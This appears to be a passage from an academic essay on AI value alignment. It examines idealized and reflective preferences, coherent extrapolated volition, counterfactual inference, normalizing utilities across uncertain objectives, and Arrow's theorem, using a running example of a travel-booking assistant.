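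The assistant now has to model Maya's model of her own values, with one variable for what she values and another for what she believes she values. Both can still be hidden facts about her, as the reduction requires, but the first is a fact only if something stable lies behind her feelings. If her enjoyment of a night train depends on whether someone first described it as a treat or a hardship, she may be estimating something that doesn't exist.

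## Preferences people would have on reflection

Maya may be wrong about what she values, and she may also be wrong about the trips. Suppose she flies because she thinks the train emits almost as much as the plane, and would switch if she saw the real figures. Many people would then want her assistant to book the train. On this view, a system should serve a person's reflective preferences, what the person would want under idealized conditions such as full information and time to think.

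The wants in the earlier models caused what Maya did, but a preference she would have on reflection cannot cause anything if she never forms it. It can still look like an ordinary hidden fact, because even Maya may not know it.

### Ideal advisers

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without error. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want the ill Lonnie to want, not what Lonnie-Plus would want to drink himself, since he is not ill.

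Michael Smith, who defends a related view in *The Moral Problem* (1994), uses the example of a squash player to show why the better self should give advice rather than be a model to copy. The player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But in his present state he may lash out if he does that, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

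David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. An addict may desire a drug but wish not to desire it. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

These philosophers would have Maya reflect in different ways. Railton would give her the emissions figures and correct her reasoning. Lewis would have her vividly imagine both journeys, including the cold platform at two in the morning. Smith would also have her make her desires more coherent, which might count against flying if she already avoids meat for the sake of the climate. Imagining the cold platform could lead her to prefer the plane, while making her desires more coherent could lead her to prefer the train.

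### Why a reflective preference is not a latent cause

Let $D$ stand for Maya's present dispositions, including what she values, what she believes and how she responds to arguments. Let $P$ be an imagined procedure, such as a weekend of reading about emissions. Her actual booking $a$ and her reflective preference $R_P$ are then

$$a=g(D,s,\varepsilon),\qquad R_P=f_P(D),$$

where $s$ is the situation in which she books and $\varepsilon$ covers chance influences. Her dispositions cause the booking. The function $f_P$ computes what she would prefer if she went through the procedure, which she may never do. If a modeller deleted $R_P$ from the world model, every prediction of her bookings would stay the same, whereas deleting her actual concern for emissions would make the predictions worse.

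Similarly, a glass that was never dropped would have shattered if someone had dropped it, but the shattering never happened, so it had no effects. The structure of the glass is real and does have effects, so one can learn about it by tapping the glass. In the same way, one can learn about $R_P$ from Maya's bookings, because $R_P$ and the bookings both depend on $D$.

There are apparent exceptions. If Maya takes the train because she expects she would regret flying if she knew more, her present belief about $R_P$ causes her choice. In Railton's example, Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids, feel better, and come to want them, so his real interest seems to explain how his wants change. But the causes are his dehydration and what fluids do to his body, and Railton grounds the interest in facts like these.

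Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, classify possible targets for AI systems. One such target is what people would prefer if they were procedurally rational. Dale and Saad count this as both a psychological target, because it can be described in psychological terms, and a procedural target, because it is the output of a procedure. A person's actual preferences are also a psychological target, but they exist without anyone specifying a procedure.

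### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of questions we can answer with a causal model. Suppose some employees at Maya's company have read its report on travel emissions.

$$P(\text{train}\mid\text{read}),\qquad P(\text{train}\mid do(\text{read})),\qquad P(\text{train}_{\text{read}}\mid\text{not read},\text{plane}).$$

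The left-hand quantity is the observed share of readers who take the train, which may be high only because people who already care about emissions are more likely to open the report. The middle one is about intervening, and the company could estimate it by giving the report to randomly chosen employees. The right-hand one is a counterfactual, the probability that someone who did not read the report and flew, as Maya did, would have taken the train if they had read it.

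Even a perfect experiment may not answer the counterfactual question. Suppose a very large trial shows that 50 per cent of employees take the train without the report and 70 per cent with it. Let $q$ be the share who would fly without it and take the train with it. The 70 per cent consists of these people and those who would take the train either way, who make up at most 50 per cent, so $q$ is at least 0.2. It is at most 0.5, since only half the employees fly without the report. For a non-reader who flew,

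$$0.4=\frac{0.2}{0.5}\ \le\ P(\text{train}_{\text{read}}\mid\text{not read},\text{plane})\ \le\ \frac{0.5}{0.5}=1.$$

The probability is 0.4 if the report never puts anyone off taking the train. It is 1 if the report persuades every flyer to take the train but also puts 30 per cent of employees off it. Both possibilities fit the trial results exactly, so more participants would not help distinguish them. Settling on a probability requires either other evidence about how individuals respond or an assumption, such as that the report never puts anyone off the train.

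Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual makes the assumptions explicit. The modeller writes an equation for how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors, then uses the evidence about Maya to update the probabilities of her background factors. Next, the modeller changes the equation for reading so that she has read the report, and recomputes her choice with the same background factors. This requires the equations to be right and to still hold in the imagined situation. That is a modest assumption for one report but an enormous one for a thousand years of reflection, because nobody has observed a person in anything like that situation.

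*Indirect decision theory*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website about AI alignment, defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". A machine would then choose the action $a$ that maximizes expected utility given $do(a)$. The $do$ covers the machine's intervention in the world, while the utility function uses the judgement the writer would reach after a kind of reflection that may never take place.

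### Extrapolating one person's wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, and correcting one mistaken belief is enough to get from his decision to his volition.

The full proposal covers humanity as a whole, but most of its parts also apply to one person. A machine would estimate what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person he wishes to be, and had grown up further alongside other people. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he wants to protect people. Examining his mind shows that he actually hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition,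 because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that computes a volition a "dynamic" and admits that somebody has to define it. The essay also names three ways in which an extrapolation can become less trustworthy:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when Maya's verdict would depend on chance events during her reflection.
- **Muddle** is inconsistency, as when she would complain about whichever ticket she got.
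- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

Box B is very close to what Fred asked for. Yudkowsky advises people helping a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because we extrapolate badly and like to interfere in other people's lives for their own good.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the idea with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. Someone who brings lemonade has worked out what the friend would ask for after looking inside. The article lists three ways to extrapolate what an individual wants: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, perhaps with more self-control. It adds that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

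Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to make such a goal mathematically precise. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a machine's values through a process that would identify them, without listing them. Christiano proposes defining a mathematical model of a human brain and a simulated environment in which it can think for a very long time with powerful computers. The machine's utility function is whatever this simulated person eventually settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a critical essay on the idea, compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below an astronomically large limit. The definition is exact even if nobody can complete the count, and a machine could form reasonable estimates of the utility function without running the whole simulation. Christiano did not consider his proposal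 an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he thought every earlier precise goal he knew of would obviously lead to terrible consequences.

The precision comes from specifying details that ordinary talk about reflection leaves open. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises the questions of whose brain to model, from what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even deciding whether the modelled person should be able to get hungry is difficult. Hungry people may be less charitable and think less clearly, but someone who could never be hungry might have less sympathy for those who are.

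Christiano and colleagues' paper on eliciting latent knowledge sketches a later version that relies less on such strange circumstances. Maya would say which of her possible near futures she trusts most to continue her deliberation. The Maya in that future would then choose again, and so on. The people in this chain would live fairly normal lives, protected by a machine. Each step is easier to imagine than a mind thinking alone in a computer for centuries, but the outcome may still depend on the early choices.

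### Comparing lives that one person cannot combine

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel objects that an ideal adviser with full information may be impossible, even in principle, because the adviser would have to learn what each possible life is like. Descriptions would leave out much of this. Living the lives one after another would change the adviser, and some experiences depend on ignorance. For example, someone who has already lived in many societies cannot find out what it is like to know only one small religious community.

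One could try to solve this by having the adviser live one life, forget it, live the next in the same way, and finally recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubts that this would produce a competent judge. Remembering a contented life in a small community alongside a thousand other lives differs from living it. The adviser might find the life unbearably narrow because of those other memories, although the person who lived it never did.

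Connie Rosati makes a complementary argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What a person can appreciate depends on character as well as information. To fully appreciate years of solitary travel, Maya may need a temperament that makes family life look stifling, and the reverse may hold too. If the adviser keeps Maya's temperament, she cannot fully appreciate some lives. If she acquires the capacities each life requires, she becomes so different from Maya that it is unclear why Maya should accept her verdict about what is good for Maya.

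Both arguments are strongest against proposals to rank whole lives. They barely weaken the claim that Maya would prefer the train if she knew the emissions figures, because she could take each route a few times and remember both well enough to compare them. A much less ideal adviser is enough for an assistant that books tickets, but Christiano's proposal and coherent extrapolated volition are meant to guide far larger decisions.

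### Dispositions as facts

A reductionist can accept that a reflective preference causes nothing and still call it a fact. The packaged glass is fragile, and engineers can calculate how a fall would break it without dropping it. Maya's dispositions are facts too, and a causal world model that includes them in enough detail can calculate what she would conclude after any specified procedure. The Scientist AI should eventually contain such a model, since Fornasiere and colleagues want it to represent causes and "what is and might otherwise have been". They also say that accurately evaluating the counterfactuals used in its training is an open problem. Those counterfactuals concern the effects of its own answers, which is a narrower subject than a lifetime of human thought.

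*25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* pursues the same idea but sets aside the practical obstacles by assuming unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The project then sets out rules for attributing beliefs and values to each brain. Its designers hoped to turn a philosophical problem into an engineering one, but choosing those rules still requires philosophical judgment.

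Once someone has fixed the procedure, the reply succeeds. The model's uncertainty about the verdict is simply its uncertainty about Maya:

$$P(R_P=r\mid\text{data})=\sum_{D}\mathbf{1}[f_P(D)=r]\;P(D\mid\text{data}).$$

Suppose that in one procedure, Maya reads accurate evidence on emissions, costs and delays alone over a weekend. In the other, she reads the same evidence and then spends an evening with three friends, who remind her how exhausted she is after a night on the train and how little she sees of her daughter. Nobody lies to her in either case. Her assistant considers three hypotheses about how she would respond.

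| Maya's dispositions | Probability | Verdict after reading alone | Verdict after talking to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence convinces her for good | 0.3 | Train | Train |
| The evidence convinces her, but her friends change her mind | 0.5 | Train | Plane |
| She prefers speed whatever she learns | 0.2 | Plane | Plane |

The probability that Maya's reflective preference is the train is 0.8 under the reading procedure and 0.3 under the discussion procedure. Suppose the assistant learns enough about her to be certain that the middle row describes her. It then knows that she would choose the train after reading and the plane after talking, but it still does not know which ticket to buy because the two procedures give different answers.

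It could give each procedure half the weight, but somebody would have to choose that rule too. The choice of procedure is therefore part of the bridge principle, and a better causal model of Maya cannot replace it. The model may show whether her friends swayed her with reasons or social pressure, but someone would still have to decide whether that matters, as with Bob and Diana.

### Choosing the procedure

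The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had treated idealized attitudes as something like his best guess about what makes things valuable, examined this choice in 2021. If designers had written a machine's goal into a known place in its program, they could make the machine more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same. People have no goal stored in a known place, only conflicting desires and habits that idealization is supposed to turn into coherent values. Nobody can judge an idealization procedure by whether it preserved a person's true values, because those values are defined as whatever the procedure produces.

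Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns about it in advance may regard it as brainwashing, but would regard it as an insight after reading it. An idealization in which people read every book must include this one, and leaving it out requires a reason that doesn't assume altruism is correct.

Philosophical arguments can have the same effect. Dale and Saad discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us no reason to trust them. One such argument casts doubt on selfish values but not on impartial benevolence. If Maya read it, she might give her own convenience less weight and take the train, although the argument contains no information about either trip. The booking could therefore depend on whether the argument belongs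 on her reading list.

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), points out that we know which conditions are ideal for telling the time because they are the ones under which people get it right. Those who think Maya's idealized preferences set the standard, rather than merely indicate some independent truth, need another reason to prefer some conditions to others. Giving her the emissions figures is easy to justify because it corrects errors about what her options are. But that reason doesn't settle whether her love of comfort should yield to her wish to care less about comfort.

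Perhaps Maya could choose the reflection procedure herself. Coherent extrapolated volition includes this idea, since it extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated. Carlsmith objects that her actual wishes about how to reflect may conflict too, or depend on her mood. If those wishes settle which procedure is right, she also cannot be mistaken about them, and someone who wanted to avoid all further evidence would get an idealized self who knew very little.

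Using her idealized wishes instead is circular, because those wishes depend on which procedure she goes through. After a weekend alone, Maya might say that reading was the better procedure because friends would have swayed her. After the evening with her friends, she might say that discussion was better because they saw what she had missed. She would then endorse whichever procedure she had gone through, and as Carlsmith notes, the same would be true of a good enough brainwashing.

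Defenders of extrapolation have partial answers. Yudkowsky excludes the reflections of a person in a padded cell, because real people develop in contact with others and because social influences can make them kinder. That would favour Maya's evening with her friends, although the appeal to kindness is itself a value judgement. An Arbital article considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for after learning that these preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the circularity is explained, the article suggests a simpler form of help, such as letting people choose their own toppings. This is sensible for pizza, but it abandons the extrapolated preference in the cases where different ways of reflecting lead to different answers.

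### What convergence would show

If every reasonable procedure ended with Maya choosing the train, her assistant would not have to choose among them. Such agreement would be an important fact about Maya, and we could in principle discover it using a causal model. Smith's theory depends on much stronger agreement. He expects all fully rational people to converge on the same desires, and accepts that if they would not, the reasons for action he describes do not exist.

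If the procedures converged, that would not show that their shared verdict had caused anything or was right. They might agree because they all expose Maya to the same persuasive mistake. Somebody must also decide which procedures are reasonable, because the results will diverge if brainwashing is included. Yudkowsky left open whether different satisfactory starting definitions would lead to the same endpoint or to several, each the best by its own standard.

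Partial agreement among a person's idealized selves could still be very useful. Carlsmith thinks few of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, even if they disagree about other things. Yudkowsky would make it easier for our distant idealized selves to prevent things than to demand them. If there is an 80 per cent chance that our far wiser selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, we need not fill our lives with it, but we should probably not let anyone destroy the cheesecake we have. Similarly, an assistant could refuse to make a booking that Maya would regret under nearly every procedure for reflection, but let her choose between train and plane.

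Experiments on deliberation give some idea of how often real procedures lead to different results. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a twelve-person citizens' jury in Queensland on the future of a disputed road through rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the discussion that followed. Private reflection may therefore account for much of the change, but the discussion came second, when the jurors may have had less left to reconsider.

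Discussion had a clearer effect in Colorado. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, describes how about sixty people there met in small groups to discuss questions such as whether the United States should join a treaty on global warming. Groups from liberal Boulder grew more supportive of the treaty and groups from conservative Colorado Springs more opposed, even in the opinions people gave privately afterwards. If Maya is like these participants, her verdict on emissions could depend on which friends she invites to discuss them.

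Discussion under other rules produces different results. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 Deliberative Polls, in which people from a random sample read balanced briefings and talk in mixed groups with a moderator. These groups showed no regular or strong drift towards extremes. This is encouraging for forum designers, but it also confirms that the design affects the outcome.

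All these people deliberated for days at most, so we learn little from them about where centuries of thought would lead. Such experiments are also limited in what they can show about individuals. Suppose a trial assigned travellers at random to read alone or to talk with friends, and 60 per cent of each group ended up preferring the train. The two procedures would appear to agree, yet up to 80 per cent of the travellers could have ended up with the opposite preference under the other procedure. The trial could not detect this, because nobody can go through both procedures from the same starting point.

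## Comparing reward scales across hypotheses

Even if everyone agreed on how Maya should reflect, her assistant might have to book a ticket before it knew what she would conclude. After her train ride, it assigns probability 0.776 to her wanting low emissions and 0.224 to her wanting speed. When it weighed booking against asking her, it counted the right ticket as 1 and the wrong one as 0 under both objectives, which assumes a mistake would matter equally either way. But Maya might hate a slow trip if she wants speed, and only slightly regret flying if she wants low emissions. The right ticket can depend on how much each mistake would matter to her, and her bookings may not reveal that.

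### One utility function or several

When the assistant decides whether to pack Maya an umbrella, it averages over states of the weather, $s$. When it chooses her ticket, it averages over objectives, θ. For an action $a$, the two averages are

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u_\theta(a).$$

The average on the left uses a single utility function. Multiplying it by ten multiplies every action's average by ten, so the best action stays the same. The average on the right uses a different utility function for each objective. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. But those choices determine the function only up to a positive rescaling and a shift, much as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or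 Fahrenheit. Shifting the function for one objective adds the same amount to every ticket's average, so the best ticket stays the same, but rescaling it can change which ticket is best.

| Ticket | Worth if she wants low emissions | Worth if she wants speed | Average | Average with speed utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0 | 10 | 2.24 | 22.4 |
| Train | 8 | 4 | 7.10 | 15.2 |

With the original numbers, the assistant should book the train, but multiplying the speed utilities by ten, or by any factor above about 4.6, means it should book the plane instead.

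Maya's bookings cannot show which scale is right. Under the Boltzmann rule, her chance of taking the train depends on the product of β and the gap in worth between the tickets, where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If she wants speed and has heard of no strike, the gap is 6, and a β of 0.37 makes her take the train one time in ten. If the gap is 60, a β of 0.037 gives the same prediction. The two scales therefore give the same likelihoods and the same posterior but lead to opposite decisions.

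The designers could require β to be the same under every objective. Maya's error rate would then measure how much she cares. She errs one time in ten under either objective, so the two gaps would be equal and the train would win. But this assumes she books equally carefully whatever she wants. If people who want speed also book in a hurry, their extra mistakes would make them seem to care less about speed.

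Boutilier (2003) pointed out the general problem for systems that average over possible utility functions, as many methods for learning preferences do. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, showed that a hypothesis's probability and its scale affect decisions only through their product. Let $k_\theta$ be the gap between the best and worst outcomes under θ. The loudness of θ is then

$$L(\theta)=\frac{P(\theta)\,k_\theta}{\sum_{\vartheta}P(\vartheta)\,k_\vartheta}.$$

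The loudness of low emissions is 0.776 × 8 / (0.776 × 8 + 0.224 × 6), or about 0.82. Multiplying the speed utilities by ten lowers it to about 0.32. With only two tickets, the assistant should book the train whenever the loudness of low emissions is above one half. Loudnesses add up to 1, but they are not the probabilities of anything. Someone could have the right probability that Maya wants speed and still not know what loudness to give that hypothesis.

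### Giving each objective an equal say

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have the same difficulty when they average over moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose the principle of equal say, which gives equally probable theories equal influence when nothing makes them comparable. The simplest way to apply it is range normalization. Ted Lockhart's version counts the best option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. The assistant did the same when it counted the right ticket as 1 and the wrong one as 0.

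Range normalization depends only on each theory's best and worst outcomes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a utilitarian theory on which the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. When a murderer comes to her door, she could save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she should tell the truth, even if she gives the second theory a probability of one in a hundred million.

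Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance normalization, which divides each theory's values by their standard deviation. This scales down the values of a theory that sorts nearly everything into "forbidden" and "allowed", because those values are far apart on average. They justify the method by treating a theory's values for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space. A theory that is indifferent between all the options lies on the diagonal and has no influence, and the standard deviation is proportional to a theory's distance from the diagonal. Measuring distance by the largest difference along any one coordinate would give range normalization instead. Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, says in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their search in a sense failed, because no method was clearly the best.

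Another candidate, which *best utility normalisation method to date* presents favourably, rescales utility functions so that each has the same gap in utility between its best policy and a random one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject a similar rule because it treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one hypothesis says Maya values three of four tickets at 10 and the fourth at 0, and another says she values one at 10 and three at 0. The best ticket is 2.5 above the average under the first hypothesis and 7.5 above it under the second. Equalizing these gaps would make her dislike of one ticket under the first hypothesis count three times as much as her liking for one under the second.

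All these methods also need a list of options. If the list contains only the plane and the train, every method makes the two gaps equal, so the train wins. If the booking site adds a private jet, worth −72 if Maya wants low emissions and 10 if she wants speed, range normalization changes the result. Choosing the train over the plane now gains only 8/80 = 0.1 if she wants low emissions but still loses 1 if she wants speed. The plane wins by 0.92 to 0.78, although nobody would book the jet. Variance normalization over these three tickets also reverses the decision.

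One can avoid this by normalizing over every set of options Maya might ever face, weighted by how likely she is to face it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this broad version, partly because it lets a decision matter more under one theory than another, but they admit it is much harder to use. It also needs a prior over possible decisions, which does not measure how much Maya cares.

Normalizing each decision separately has another drawback. Suppose Maya is taking three trips, and her objective is equally likely to be speed, low emissions or comfort. On each trip she chooses between two tickets. The first is better by 1 under two of the objectives and worse by 10 under the third, and the third objective is different each time. Normalizing each trip separately gives the objectives equal weight, so she always gets the first ticket. Over the three trips, she gains 2 and loses 10 under each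 objective, so the other tickets would have been better whatever she wanted. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that sequences of choices like this are a problem for several methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalization.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted variance normalization to agents that act over many steps, and tested it in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. At each step every theory scores the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting each theory's scores by its probability. Theory $i$ gives action $a$ the score

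$$z_i(a)=\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $Q_i(a)$ is how good the theory expects the action to be in the long run, $\mu_i$ is the average of these values over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ is the theory's typical spread. They measure this spread over the situations that the agent encounters while following its own policy. An assistant built this way could therefore change the exchange rate between speed and emissions by changing which trips it plans.

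### Bargaining without a common scale

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works out the details of the imaginary parliament. For Maya, about 78 delegates would represent low emissions and 22 speed. They bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives the majority a reason to compromise. No lottery is actually held, and the option with the most votes wins. Over ten trips, the speed delegates might accept nine trains in return for a flight home on Maya's daughter's birthday.

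Each side needs only its own preferences to bargain, so nobody has to say how a lost hour compares with a kilogram of emissions. But bargaining also involves a decision about weights, because it makes each side's power depend only on its probability. Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that separate votes can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single vote on all of Maya's future trips would avoid this cycle, but nobody could work out the result.

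Ecoffet and Lehman tried something similar, giving each theory an equal budget of votes to use over time. They found that this method could be insensitive to the stakes and miss good compromises. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* discusses a simpler rule for charitable donations, splitting the money in proportion to each theory's probability. An assistant using this rule would book the plane on about 22 of every 100 trips, whether or not speed mattered most on those trips.

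Fairness is a reason to give voters equal influence, but it doesn't apply to hypotheses about what Maya wants. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that she slightly prefers flying to taking the train and a 10 per cent chance that flying terrifies her. Most people would book the train. An assistant that normalized rewards over these two options would book the plane, because normalizing discards the difference between a slight preference and terror.

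### A shared yardstick

We can distinguish a slight preference from terror because so much else about Maya is the same under both hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when two moral views differ on only one issue, we can treat them as agreeing about the importance of everything else. The designers could likewise assume that an extra euro is worth the same to Maya whatever she wants from her trip. If she would pay 60 euros more to fly when she wants speed, and 80 more to take the train when she wants low emissions, the reward gaps have a ratio of 6 to 8, as in the original table, and the train is the better choice.

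However, different yardsticks can give different answers. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years, and a drug would give someone nine more years. A utilitarian values the drug at 9 units whatever the patient's age, while the prioritarian values it at 1 unit for a sixteen-year-old and about 0.54 for a sixty-four-year-old. If the two theories are scaled to value the drug equally for the younger patient, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. If they are scaled to agree on the older patient, it is worth about 17. In Maya's case, using euros as the yardstick would mislead the assistant if people who want low emissions also tend to care less about money.

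In reward learning, *MORAL* (2022) sets its weights by asking for preferences between outcomes. It first divides each learned reward function by the total reward that its own best policy earns, so that one answer cannot rule out too many possible weights. The result of this division depends on each scale's zero point. Maya's speed utilities of 10 and 4 become 1 and 0.4, but adding 90 to both beforehand, which changes none of her choices, would shrink the gap from 0.6 to 0.06. The preference questions help more than the division does, as long as someone can answer them. Maya can say how many hours a tonne of emissions is worth to her if she cares about both speed and emissions, but if she cares about only one, she has no such trade-off to report.

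One could also rank the objectives strictly, so that speed mattered only when tickets had equal emissions. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that such a ranking fixes the relative importance of the values across all cases. Maya would then have to accept a day's delay to save a gram of carbon dioxide.

### The scale inside the assistance game

An assistance game avoids this problem because its designers write the reward as $R(s,a;\theta)$, which puts the rewards for every objective on one scale. The machine can then average them without checking whether they are comparable. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* similarly starts from values that are absolute numbers.

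The game with paperclips and staples shows how much the designers decide when they set a common reward scale. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The designers could just as well have made a paperclip, or a staple, worth 1 under every objective.

| Scale | Average worth of a paperclip | Average worth of a staple | Best batch |
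|---|---|---|---|
| The two values add up to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 of each |
| A paperclip is always worth 1 | 1 | 4.56 | 90 staples |
| A staple is always worth 1 | 4.56 | 1 | 90 paperclips |

A human who knew θ and chose the best batch would choose the same batch on all three scales, so we cannot tell from that human's choices which formula is right. The game avoids this problem only because its designers chose a scale in advance, as part of their bridge principle.

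### Probabilities and utilities over ordinary states

A reductionist can reply that choices do not separate probabilities from utilities for ordinary facts either. Leonard Savage's classic theory of decisions infers people's beliefs from the bets they accept, but it assumes that a prize is worth the same to them whatever happens. Health insurance is a familiar counterexample, since money may be worth more or less to people when they are ill. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) what follows if one drops this assumption. For any positive numbers $c_s$,

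$$P(s)\,u(a,s)=\big[P(s)\,c_s\big]\cdot\big[u(a,s)/c_s\big].$$

Rescaling the terms in the first brackets to add up to 1 gives a new set of probabilities that fits the person's choices equally well.

Suppose Maya can pay 20 euros for insurance that pays out 100 if there is a strike, and doesn't mind whether she buys it. She would gain 80 euros if there is a strike and lose 20 if there isn't. If a euro is worth the same to her either way, she must think the probability of a strike is 0.2. If a euro is worth twice as much to her when a strike leaves her stranded, she must think the probability is 1/9, or about 0.11. No bet on strikes could distinguish these two cases, because her choices depend only on the probability of each outcome multiplied by how much a euro is worth to her in that outcome.

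This is a good answer to the claim that only objectives mix up probability and scale. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions of a person can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. There may then be a fact about whether Maya's probability for a strike is 0.2 or 0.11, and about how badly she wants speed. The strength of that desire would be one more latent variable, and her frustration at delays could be evidence about it.

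The assistant can buy the right insurance without separating Maya's probability from her utility, because her own choices already show how heavily she weighs what happens in a strike against what happens otherwise. Her choices do not show how to weigh speed against low emissions as rival hypotheses about her, because they reflect only the one she actually wants. An exception is when Maya has to buy the ticket in January and is unsure what she will want in March, because her choice then weighs the two possible wants against each other. When she knows what she wants and only the assistant is unsure, the assistant has to get the weights from another source. Even a perfect measure of her frustration would supply them only when combined with a rule that stronger wants count for more. Most people would accept that rule, but it is another bridge principle.

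The reply therefore removes the difference for inference but not for decisions. How much this matters depends on how uncertain the assistant is. Fallenstein and Stiennon note that a machine unsure of someone's preferences can look for more evidence, whereas a society whose members want different things cannot find out which of them is right. If the probability of the low-emissions hypothesis rose to 0.99, the speed utilities would have to be 132 times larger, rather than 4.6 times, for the assistant to choose the plane.

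But the scale also affects whether the assistant should look for that evidence. Suppose asking Maya a question would settle what she wants, but the interruption would lower her utility by 1.5 under either objective. On the original scale, the answer is worth 1.34 on average, which is less than 1.5, so the assistant should book the train without asking. If the utilities under the speed objective are ten times larger, including the loss from interrupting her, the answer is worth 6.21 on average and the average loss is 4.52, so the assistant should ask.

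## Whether a group has an objective to infer

An assistant that is unsure what Maya wants can ask her. Suppose it has to arrange a meeting for Maya and two colleagues, Omar and Lena, who must all attend in the same way. It already knows exactly what each of them wants, and they want different things. If the team has an objective of its own, the assistant might infer it from their three individual objectives, but otherwise somebody has to create one.

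Assistance games usually avoid this question by including only one human, as in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. But a powerful system would affect many people, who would disagree about other things besides travel.

### A majority that goes in a circle

Maya likes the train best, then the plane, then a video call. Omar prefers the plane, then the call, then the train. Lena prefers the call, then the train, then the plane. Maya and Lena both prefer the train to the plane, Maya and Omar prefer the plane to the call, and Omar and Lena prefer the call to the train. Whatever the assistant books, two of the three would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority's preferences can form a cycle like this even when each person's ranking is consistent.

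The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
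- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no one whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five.

The theorem concerns rules that must work for every team, so it does not show that Maya's team has no objective. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, the new group ranking would not have to resemble the old one in any particular way. There could be a best ranking for these three people even if no acceptable rule covered everyone else. But here each option is in exactly the same position as the other two, so any rule that treats the people alike and the options alike must produce a three-way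 tie.

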